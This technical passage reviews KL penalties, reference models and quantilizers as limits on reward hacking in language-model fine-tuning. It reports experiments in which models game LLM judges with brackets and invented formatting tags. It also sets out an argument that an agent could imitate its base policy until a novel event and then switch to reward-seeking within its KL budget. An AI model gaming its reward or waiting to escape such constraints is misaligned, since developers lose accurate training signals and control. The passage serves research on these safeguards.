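*DAPO* (2025) keeps the clipping against the previous policy and has no KL term. (It is unrelated to the StarCraft researchers' method of the same name, which penalizes divergence from the agent's earlier version.) According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of two families of open models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, dropped the penalty so that training could take the models further from their starting point. The developers of Kimi K2, another open model, kept it to stabilize training.

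Another reason to drop the reference model is that computing the penalty requires running it, a second copy of the model, on every answer. GRPO had already saved memory by omitting the value function, the separate network that PPO trains to predict future reward. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this cut the number of models in memory from three to two. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) also removes the reference model, "for simplicity and memory saving".

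Training a reasoning model can take thousands of steps, and the model can move far from its reference. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy to balance exploration against stability. The formula still contains a reference model, but by the rule for repeated tilting, each replacement weakens the penalty for moving away from the original reference.

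These choices are sensible if the reward is close to what the developers want. There is little reason to stay near a reference model that gets most problems wrong, and a checker that compares final answers leaves less room for error than a reward model does. The argument is much weaker when the score comes from another model's judgement.

### What happens when the penalty goes

Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, with the two kinds of reward. One was a program that checked the final answer. The other was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that read the question, the correct answer and the trained model's reply, then rated the reply's correctness from 1 to 5. Both also gave points for following the required format. The table shows the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly:

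| Source of the reward | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Checking program | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the checking program, the KL penalty brought no improvement and held the smaller model back. With the judge, the larger model fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent without any restraint but rose to 55.5 percent with a KL penalty. In the unrestrained runs, the researchers saw replies fill up with brackets and invented formatting tags, which fooled the judge even though it had the correct answer. They did not tune the penalty's weight, so a better weight might have done less harm or given more protection.

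Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularization, which does not use a reference model. It penalizes the size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the reward changes as the model's parameters change. They hypothesize that exploits tend to lie on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, so training should prefer flat regions. The method did best in all four rows. They point out that a proxy could have a flat region where it is wrong, in which case the method might encourage reward hacking. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas words are discrete. Because nothing ties the model to its starting point, the method has no equivalent of the KL bound on rare harms.

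Training can go wrong even when a program checks the answers. On MATH, a harder test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250 but got worse on most of the others. On questions that the original model answered correctly 60 to 80 percent of the time, accuracy fell from 76.2 percent at step 250 to 73.9 percent at step 1,000. The researchers consider this a mild form of reward hacking.

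Their results also include a case where moving the anchor helped. They trained models to summarize posts from the website Reddit, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the stand-in for true utility. Every 200 steps they replaced the reference with the current model. The table shows how often the larger reward model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary, in percent:

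| Model | Fixed reference | Reference replaced every 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5 | 82.0 |

By the formula for repeated tilting, five rounds with a weight of 0.3 should match a single run with a weight of 0.06. The two runs reached similar proxy rewards, but the one that replaced its reference model earned clearly more true reward. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the training path. After the reward levels off in each round, further steps seem to settle the model in a flatter region, where the reward model is more accurate. This benefit is an average over ordinary summaries, and replacing the reference model still removes any limit on how likely a rare, harmful output can become.

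### Preference optimization and its hidden anchor

Developers can also train on people's preferences without running reinforcement learning at all. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by turning the KL-penalized problem into ordinary classification. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) both set out the derivation, which has four steps:

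1. Take the tilting formula, rearranged as in the previous section to give the reward: r(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/γ(y)) + β·ln Z.
2. Assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer w to answer l is σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).
3. Subtract the two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels.
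4. Put the model in training, π, in the place of π*, and adjust it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The loss for each pair is then:

−ln σ( β·ln(π(w)/γ(w)) − β·ln(π(l)/γ(l)) )

There is no longer a reward model, but a frozen copy of the reference model, γ, remains. The KL penalty is now implicit. The loss has no divergence term, but each answer's gain is measured relative to γ.

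The weight β still controls how far the model moves from the reference model. Suppose people prefer w to l nine times out of ten. The loss is lowest when the model predicts this rate, which requires the ratio of w's probability to l's to be 9^(1/β) times what it is under the reference model. With β = 1 this factor is 9. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion.

If people always prefer w, the loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes, so it no longer keeps the model close to the reference. In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) describe this criticism and the remedy proposed with it, identity preference optimization (IPO), which drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and limits the gap between the model and the reference.

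The loss also depends only on the answers in the training pairs, which people judged in advance. DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, and lowers the rejected one more. Suppose both start at 1 percent, and training lowers the preferred answer to 0.1 percent and the rejected one to 0.001 percent. The loss falls, and almost 1.9 percentage points of probability move to answers that nobody compared. The theoretical link to a KL penalty holds for the exact optimum, with enough data to determine the probability of every answer. A model trained on a limited set of pairs may be much further from its reference than β suggests.

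In Ackermann and colleagues' summarization test, DPO did worse than GRPO with a fixed reference for all four models. The gap ranged from half a point for the larger Pythia model to 16 points for the smaller one. Replacing DPO's reference during training changed its results by less than 2 points in either direction.

### Preference optimization without a reference

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model from the loss, which saves the memory and computing time that the frozen copy would need. It scores an answer by the average log-probability per token that the model being trained gives it, instead of by the answer's gain over the reference. Averaging keeps the model from scoring better merely by changing an answer's length. SimPO also requires the preferred answer to score higher than the rejected answer by a set margin.

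Without a reference model, the loss does not depend on where the model started. Suppose the average per-token log-probability of the preferred answer falls from −1 to −2 while that of the rejected answer falls from −1.2 to −4. The gap between them grows from 0.2 to 2, so the loss improves. But a 100-token preferred answer is now e^100 times less likely than before.

Afanasyev and Iov call this kind of damage "unlearning" and designed SLIME, which also uses no reference model, to prevent it. Their loss has three parts. The first rewards the model for giving the preferred answer a high probability. The second penalizes it when the probability of any token in the rejected answer becomes very low, since rejected answers often contain sound grammar and partly correct reasoning. The third widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities until it reaches a fixed size.

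They compared the methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each model first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example answers, and then through one round of preference training. MT-Bench grades answers on a scale up to 10. Arena-Hard counts how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a baseline model, here the standard instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3. Each cell shows the MT-Bench score, then the Arena-Hard score:

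| Model | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4.56, 7.5 | 4.92, 11.1 | 4.22, 7.6 | 5.49, 9.7 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 5.40, 32.1 | 5.30, 39.0 | 5.72, 25.8 | 5.93, 39.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 4.71, 7.6 | 5.15, 11.8 | 5.03, 0.7 | 6.15, 13.1 |

SimPO scored below the fine-tuned starting model in three of the six comparisons, and with Gemma it almost never won on Arena-Hard. DPO, which uses a reference model, fell below the starting model once, and only slightly. SLIME never did, though it lost to DPO on Arena-Hard with Llama. When Afanasyev and Iov removed SLIME's term that supports the preferred answer, Gemma's MT-Bench score fell from 6.15 to 5.21, the largest drop from removing any one part.

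The comparison comes from the paper that introduced SLIME, which used one setting of each method for all three models, so SimPO might do better with more careful tuning. The tests measure the quality of ordinary answers. SLIME's loss terms keep certain example answers probable, which should preserve fluency, but they don't cap the probability ratio of outputs that appear in none of the training pairs.

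### Whether early stopping or small steps can do the same work

Developers who train without a reference model still limit how much the model changes by using small learning rates, which keep each parameter update small, and by stopping after a certain number of steps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives some support to the idea that these limits are enough, because in its experiments a KL penalty had much the same effect on true reward as stopping sooner.

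Later results are less encouraging about relying only on early stopping and small learning rates. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen models on general instructions, chose the learning rate from three small values, and stopped every run early, according to how often a judge preferred the model's answers on the training prompts. These runs did worse than runs that added a KL penalty. The judge preferred the largest model's answers to the reference answers 44.2 percent of the time without the penalty and 52.8 percent with it. The smallest model gained nothing from training without the penalty. In the SLIME comparison, SimPO's collapse with Gemma happened at a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7, after a single pass through the data.

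A small learning rate by itself only delays the drift. In the boat example, updates half as large would reach the lagoon in 64 rounds instead of 32. Stopping training limits the total drift, but developers need a way to tell when to stop. They can't use the proxy reward for this, since it keeps rising while the model exploits it. In the GSM8K runs with a judge, true accuracy peaked early while the judge's scores kept rising. Finding the peak required correct answers that the training did not use.

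Without such answers, the developers could measure the KL divergence from a saved copy of the original model and stop training when it reaches a chosen limit. This again requires a fixed reference and a KL budget, but they only need to run the saved copy for occasional checks.

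## How errors in the reward get past a KL penalty

A KL penalty protects against a rare harmful output only if the proxy reward does not overrate that output too much. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how true utility changes as a language model moves away from its reference.

### The over-optimization curves

Measuring this directly would require people to judge a huge number of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true utility. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the paper trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. It then optimized language models against the proxies, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

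The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. These formulas fitted the gold score well, with a and b as constants that depend on the proxy:

- Best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d)

Under the first formula, the gold score returns to its starting level when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and under the second, about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline was gentler. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

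Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak score and to decline from it. The same KL divergence can therefore reflect different amounts of optimization. Changes in wording can add KL divergence without affecting either score, while a well-aimed change that adds little KL divergence can alter a model's behavior a lot.

The researchers also varied the weight of the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, a model trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but its gold score was no higher. The penalty resembled early stopping because it made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. The researchers warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings, and they tested it with only one size of policy and proxy. Their experiment also left out human judges' mistakes,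 since the gold model was right by definition.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It measures true utility by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers.

### How much divergence the data can support

If too much divergence spoils the result, developers need to know how much they can allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an answer from the number of comparisons that the proxy learned from. They assumed that true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no policy can then gain more than:

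σ·√( 2·min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit in K comes from the inequality that gave the KL bound on hidden cost. The limit in M arises because a policy can't reliably pick out good answers that no comparison has covered. The recommended KL budget is about ln(pM), so ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more nats.

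To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation, but plain ln M explained 99.0 percent, so the results are only weak evidence for one over the other. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The researchers chose among answers sampled from a fixed model, using best-of-n or exponential tilting, and did not train new policies.

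### Unlimited reward for almost no divergence

The bell-curve assumption matters a great deal. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked what a KL penalty can do when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−sx) for every positive s.

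Their main theorem is that if rewards under the base model are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof builds the policy:

1. Choose a gain c and a high threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, keeping their proportions to one another, and scale down everything else to make room.
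3. The average reward rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of the outputs now scores at least t.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln( (c/t) / P(U > t) ). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so this cost vanishes as t increases.

The table shows the cost in nats of gaining at least 10 points this way under three kinds of tail:

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | Power law, P(U > t) = 1/t³ | Exponential, P(U > t) = e^(−t) | Bell curve, standard deviation 1 |
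|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

When tails are light, exponential tilting gains 10 points with less KL divergence. It needs 7.6 nats with the exponential tail and 50 with the bell curve, and no other method needs less. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails, limiting the KL divergence always limits the gain, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. The KL bound on hidden cost fails for heavy tails because it uses the average of an exponential of the cost, which is infinite in that case.

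Now suppose the error is heavy-tailed and true utility is not. The policy can get its enormous proxy reward from rare outputs with enormous errors. Because its KL divergence from the base model is close to zero, its average true utility can't be noticeably higher than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem sets only an upper limit on true utility, so such a policy might also do worse than the base model.

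A policy with these properties also exists for language models, even though they choose one token at a time, because any distribution over whole texts can be reproduced by giving each next token the right probability.

A quantilizer with a fixed q can't behave this way. At t = 1,000 in the power-law column, the policy makes the top outputs 10 million times as likely as before, and a quantilizer would need a q of one in 10 million to do the same.

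The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues point out that other policies also score well under the penalty, and they think reward and divergence would more likely both grow, possibly along with true utility. The exact solution doesn't help in a heavy-tailed case, because the total Z in the tilting formula is infinite and no best policy exists.

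They are more pessimistic about a hard cap on KL divergence. A policy at its cap can raise its proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme, and it can free some of its KL budget for this by giving up a little quality on ordinary answers. They expect this trade to increase proxy reward overall once that reward is large, which would leave true utility close to where it started.

### When weaker penalties help

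The result reverses if the true utility V and the error X are independent and both light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty weight β goes to zero. Tilting multiplies each output's probability by exp((V + X)/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, V has the same distribution under the tilted policy as it would if there were no error.

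They also study a different way of optimizing, which is to draw from the base distribution and keep only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. This is a quantilizer, and raising the threshold is the same as lowering q. The outcome again depends on the tails:

- Heavy-tailed error: if the error's tail is regular enough and sufficiently heavier than that of true utility, average true utility falls back to the base distribution's average as the threshold rises.
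- Light-tailed error: if the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes a negligible fraction of the chance of one above t, average true utility grows without limit, provided that V itself has no upper limit.

Both theorems assume that the error is independent of true utility V. Exponential errors fall between the cases the theorems cover. If such an error has a decay rate of 1 and V is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, V levels off at 1.

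As an illustration, let V follow that bell curve, and let the error either follow an identical one or exceed x with probability 1/x³ (for x above 1). A quantilizer then has these averages:

| q | True utility, bell-curve error | True utility, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitator) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.001 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.000001 | 3.5 | 0.03 |

At q = 0.1 the power-law error does no damage. At smaller q, the highest-scoring outputs are almost always ordinary ones with a huge error, so the quantilizer chooses by luck. It does no worse than an imitator, but the extra selection doesn't improve its outputs.

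### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each. They also had a Llama chat model write 16,000 short texts, which they scored with Starling.

Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked like bell curves. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a bell curve and one outlier, but a standard estimate of tail weight was consistent with a light tail. The Llama texts are better evidence because nobody would use random tokens as a base distribution.

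Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, about 2.6 points above the Llama model's average, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340, so that model would almost never write it. A policy that produced this text 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved like the Llama model would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.026 points. (The printed formula has the wrong sign on the base model's average of −0.33, but the total is right.) With the same KL divergence, a quantilizer could draw from the highest-scoring 1.6 millionths of the Llama model's texts, which would raise the average much more.

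This is fairly good evidence that these models aren't prone to catastrophic Goodhart, though it covers only two of them. The search selected for high scores regardless of how likely the text was, and could try only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. A light-tailed proxy reward suggests that the error is light-tailed too, but does not prove it.

### Light-tailed errors that still do harm

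If errors in reward models are light-tailed, the theorems seem to predict that stronger optimization should help, but in the OpenAI experiments it eventually hurt. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the error and true utility are not independent. A reward model may overrate features that make an answer worse, such as padding.

Weaker assumptions than independence don't rescue the guarantee. In one of their examples, true utility follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers are scored perfectly. The proxy is then correct on average at every level of true utility, and its tails are light. But the highest scores go to mediocre answers with lucky errors, so true utility stays limited however high the threshold. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, since the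 luckiest scores go to answers at the upper edge of the mediocre range, but the conclusion is the same.)

OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or a better search might find heavy tails in the open models.

Bounding the reward of each output is a simple remedy for heavy tails, and it also caps the probability ratios of the exact solution. Bounding only the average reward doesn't work, because a policy could still reach the maximum average through a few enormous rewards with almost no KL divergence. Bounding also loses information when large rewards are real. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with clipped rewards would treat large and ruinous losses the same. In RLHF the score's scale means little in itself, so bounding it loses less, but a bounded reward model can still give a bad answer the highest score.

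### Tests of the penalty since 2025

In most recent experiments, a KL penalty reduced reward hacking somewhat or only delayed it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the scores of a 14-billion-parameter judge, with no penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All the resulting models hacked the reward to a similar degree, as measured by a stronger judge's scores.

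Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, had more success with a KL penalty. In one test, the gap between proxy reward and gold reward narrowed from 1.86 to 1.42, and the gold reward rose from 3.52 to 3.78. In another, the model refused fewer harmless requests (18.2 percent, down from 23.4) but also slightly fewer harmful ones (88.2 percent, down from 89.8).

The paper's own method reconstructs the reward by comparing the trained model's answers with the original model's. It then breaks the reconstructed reward into features, finds those that are unusually active in known cases of hacking, and penalizes them during further training. The best version cut the gap to 0.41 and refusals of harmless requests to 8.2 percent. Developers need perhaps 100 to 500 examples of hacking to use the method, so it can't easily catch a kind of exploit that nobody has noticed.

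When a model's reward is its own certainty about its answers, training tends to collapse into short, repetitive output. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 slowed this collapse in programming tasks but did not prevent it.

The penalty can even undo gains from training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies checkers that accept some wrong answers. A KL penalty pulls the mix of right and wrong answers among those accepted back towards the original model's mix. In one setting, training had already shifted this mix towards right answers, and raising the penalty weight to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. The penalty helps only if the original mix is better than the one training would reach.

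### Penalizing only doubtful outputs

A uniform penalty holds back good changes along with bad ones. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, therefore apply the penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. Their method trains models that generate images from text:

- The program ranks each image against the rest of its batch by the proxy reward and by two other reward models. If the proxy ranks an image much higher than the others do, the penalty applies. This happens for about 10 percent of images.
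- The current model replaces the reference model whenever the KL divergence passes a limit, or after a set number of steps.
- Good images earn extra credit if they differ from others generated for the same prompt.

They tested it on the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two proxy rewards. One measured how accurately the image showed a requested piece of text, and the other, GenEval, measured how well it matched instructions about objects, such as their number and position. HPSv3, a model of human preferences that played no part in training, served as a check on quality:

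| Proxy reward | Training | Proxy score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text accuracy | No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Text accuracy | KL penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text accuracy | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GenEval | Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GenEval | No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
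| GenEval | KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached the same proxy scores as training without a penalty and lost much less quality. But on GenEval, the ordinary penalty kept HPSv3 scores higher, and GARDO's images scored below those of the untrained model. The GARDO paper also reports other "unseen" measures of quality, but two of these are the reward models used to decide which images to penalize, so HPSv3 is the fairer check.

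GARDO's gate works only if the other reward models don't share the proxy's mistakes. If all three overrate an image, the penalty doesn't apply to it. GARDO also moves its reference, so total drift has no limit.

### Looking for flat regions of the reward

Gradient regularization, which steers training away from sharp peaks of the proxy reward, had beaten a KL penalty on school mathematics. Ackermann and colleagues also included it in their experiment on general instructions, after tuning the strength of each method. The table shows how often the judge preferred the models' answers to the reference answers, in percent:

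| Model size | Before training | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| 3 billion | 26.3 | 52.8 | 59.2 |

The whole process was repeated for the middle model with three reward models. Gradient regularization's advantage over the KL penalty was largest when the reward model was weak, which is when protection against reward errors matters most. With the most accurate reward model, periodically replacing the reference did slightly better than gradient regularization.

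The method adds little computation. In their mathematics experiments, each update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

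## Choosing and trusting the base distribution

Quantilizers and KL penalties both limit risk relative to the base distribution γ, but neither provides a way to measure how risky γ itself is. Designers need a γ under which harm is rare, and good reason to believe that it is rare.

γ must be safe and also produce useful actions reasonably often. If only one action in a billion under γ solves the task, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably, which makes the bound on hidden cost about a billion times looser. The system must also start from the same distribution that people judged to be safe, because an approximation may give significant probability to actions that the original never includes.

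### Recordings, random actions and impact measures

Recorded human actions are the most direct choice of base distribution. If each recording is an independent example of how people do the task, replaying a random one of the top-scoring recordings gives the same cap on probability ratios as choosing among samples from a model. Carey's condition is that the average loss from whatever the proxy reward leaves out is at most k. Demonstrators can meet this condition even if they forget to forbid something, provided they rarely do it themselves. The dangerous omissions are mistakes that people make often and forget to mention. If boat players habitually ram each other and the score ignores collisions, neither the recordings nor the score gives any reason to avoid ramming.

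Replaying a recording works only if the same situation comes up again. Otherwise a network has to generalize from the recordings, which may include no example of a rare harm and may come from very few people. One person made all of Carey's Mountain Car recordings.

A random policy needs no data, and the designers know its probabilities exactly. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), a theoretical paper on imitation learning, allows the reference policy to be a behavioural clone or a uniform policy, and with a uniform policy the KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus. A robot that sends random commands to its motors is very unlikely to carry out any elaborate plan, harmful or useful. Suppose a task takes 20 steps with 10 possible actions at each, and only one sequence works. The random policy finds it on average once in 10^20 tries, and even a quantilizer with q set to one in a million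 finds it only once in 10^14. A random policy is also unsafe where one careless action can do the harm, as in steering a car.

Designers could also build γ by hand, giving an action more weight the less it changes what the agent could achieve afterwards. This avoids modelling people. But if the impact measure wrongly rates a harmful action as minor, that action becomes likely under γ, and the cap on probability ratios can't correct the mistake.

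### Prompting a language model for a good person

A pretrained language model has learned from a huge range of human writing and can be sampled on demand. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting such a model with a statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task, and that their plan follows. The distribution of the model's continuations serves as γ.

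The prompt does not guarantee that the writer is a good person, because people with bad intentions may also think of themselves as good. Adding that the writer is extremely capable should produce better plans but also raises the chance of bad outcomes. The post gives the example of a biologist who invents something very beneficial that also happens to make engineered pandemics more likely.

Choosing among many samples makes the output less like the work of people we have reason to trust. The chosen plan may come from a simulation of a biologist more capable than any alive, of an ordinary biologist doing the best work of their life, or of a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

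A comment on the post argues that this trade-off matters less than whether the training text was safe. The two concerns are connected because selection multiplies whatever unsafe share the model starts with. Nobody knows how large that share is for a model trained on web text, so the designers have no figure to put into the bound.

Another comment proposes raising the base gradually by adding the model's outputs to its training data, so that requests for "pretty good" biology research get better results over time without anyone asking for a superhuman biologist. The post's reply is that a continuous path may lead from an average human to a very dangerous model. Each round also replaces the base distribution, so nothing limits the total drift. More slowly, people could learn from AI systems and then supply a better γ themselves, but this works only if they remain as safe as they were.

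### When a model predicts people too well

A model of a person can also be too accurate to be useful. Suppose it gives 99.9 percent probability to one action, and every other action the person might take would score higher. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then takes one of the better actions 10 percent of the time and the predicted action 90 percent of the time. If the model predicted the person's action perfectly, the quantilizer would only imitate the person.

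A less accurate model of the person spreads probability over more actions, which leaves more room for selection. The designers trust the range of actions the person might take, but that trust doesn't extend to actions included only because the model predicts the person poorly.

One answer is for the designers to vary the person's circumstances slightly and collect the predicted actions. Many plans never occur to a person, so not choosing them doesn't show that the person considered them bad. The designers might list the options in a different order, make the room a little warmer or colder, or suppose that the person had just thought of some random words. Even a near-perfect predictor would then give a spread of actions, each of which the person would really have taken in one of those circumstances.

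This is only a partial answer, because the variation may affect the thing the person is deciding. For example, changing the temperature produces worse choices when the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket. The designers would probably need a different kind of variation for each domain, and they would have to judge again whether the resulting distribution is safe. Asking people to act unpredictably on purpose leaves open how they should do it.

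Another way to keep some spread is to predict what a randomly chosen member of a group would do. Even a perfect model of the group has spread, because its members differ, but γ then includes the actions of the group's worst members.

### Ordinary actions with large unseen consequences

MIRI warns about settings where ordinary actions tend to turn out very well or very badly. This warning may apply widely, because even trivial actions may have enormous effects. For example, leaving home five minutes later changes who is on the road, which could cause or prevent a fatal accident.

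Suppose every action is equally likely to cause a million units of unforeseen harm or a million units of unforeseen benefit. If only the harm counts as hidden cost, the average under γ is 500,000, and the bound for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is 5 million, even for a harmless task like making tea. The bound is useless here, but the quantilizer may still be fine. If the unforeseen effects are unrelated to the proxy reward, choosing high-scoring actions favours neither harm nor benefit, so the average effect stays at zero.

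Unseen effects are a more serious problem when they are related to the proxy reward. For example, the most profitable trades on a market might each make a crash slightly more likely, while many less profitable trades make one slightly less likely. Human traders make both kinds, so the effects roughly cancel. A quantilizer that favours profit keeps the first kind and drops the second. Carey analysed this case, in which omitted rewards are unbounded in both directions and only pure imitation has any guarantee.

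Some philosophers hold that present actions have vast, unpredictable consequences in the far future, so an action that looks harmful is about as likely as not to turn out overwhelmingly good. Others argue that the world is full of chance events, so an action only shifts the probabilities of many possible futures, and its unpredictable effects soon fade. If the second view is right, designers could measure hidden cost by how much an action changes the expected outcome, and most of the difficulty with trivial actions would disappear. The trading example would still be a problem because its effects are systematic.

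MIRI also mentions a variant, targeted-impact quantilization, in which the system has low impact within a domain the designers specify but may have a large impact elsewhere. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions how much this adds, since the procedure looks identical to ordinary quantilization.

### Why staying close to an imitator is not enough

When developers fine-tune a language model under a KL penalty, the reference is usually a model that learned to predict human text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue that such a penalty stops being reliable once the agent is capable enough.

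Part of the problem is that training an imitator makes KL(person‖imitator) small, whereas safety requires KL(agent‖person) to be small. As the careful pilot example showed, KL(agent‖person) can be infinite even when the agent matches the imitator exactly.

More data helps only slowly. After watching 1,000 races without a visit to the lagoon, a cautious statistician would still give the next race about a 1 in 1,000 chance of one. An agent can make that visit certain with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the base distribution. After a million races it would need 13.8 nats, which is still within a budget of 20.

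### What an imitator allows in a new situation

More data hardly helps in situations without precedent. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so each extra bit halves the starting weight. Programs that predicted the recorded actions well gain weight, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

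Now let E be an event that has never happened, such as the first race held at night. The proof has these steps:

1. Take any program in the imitator's collection and write a modified copy. The copy makes the same predictions until E happens and then switches to a policy with nearly the highest possible proxy reward.
2. The copy needs extra code to describe E, the proxy reward and a target for how much reward to seek, plus a fixed amount of code for searching through policies. Call the total Δ bits. The copy's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
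3. Because E has never happened, both programs have predicted every recorded action equally well. The data therefore leave the ratio of their weights unchanged.
4. This holds for every program in the collection, so when E first happens, at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's total weight belongs to programs that switch to seeking reward.
5. An agent that switches at that moment therefore has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator, or 0.69 × Δ nats. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies, which makes the stated limit looser but still true.)

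If Δ were 30 bits, the imitator would give the switch at least a one-in-a-billion chance, even though the humans in the data might never have acted that way in any circumstances. Then 21 nats of KL divergence would be enough to make the switch certain. A quantilizer would start from the same misplaced probability, but with q = 0.01 it could raise a one-in-a-billion chance to at most one in 10 million, if it quantilizes over whole plans.

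The agent can imitate the base policy, adding almost no KL divergence, until something new happens, and then use its whole KL budget. It doesn't have to cause the new event itself.

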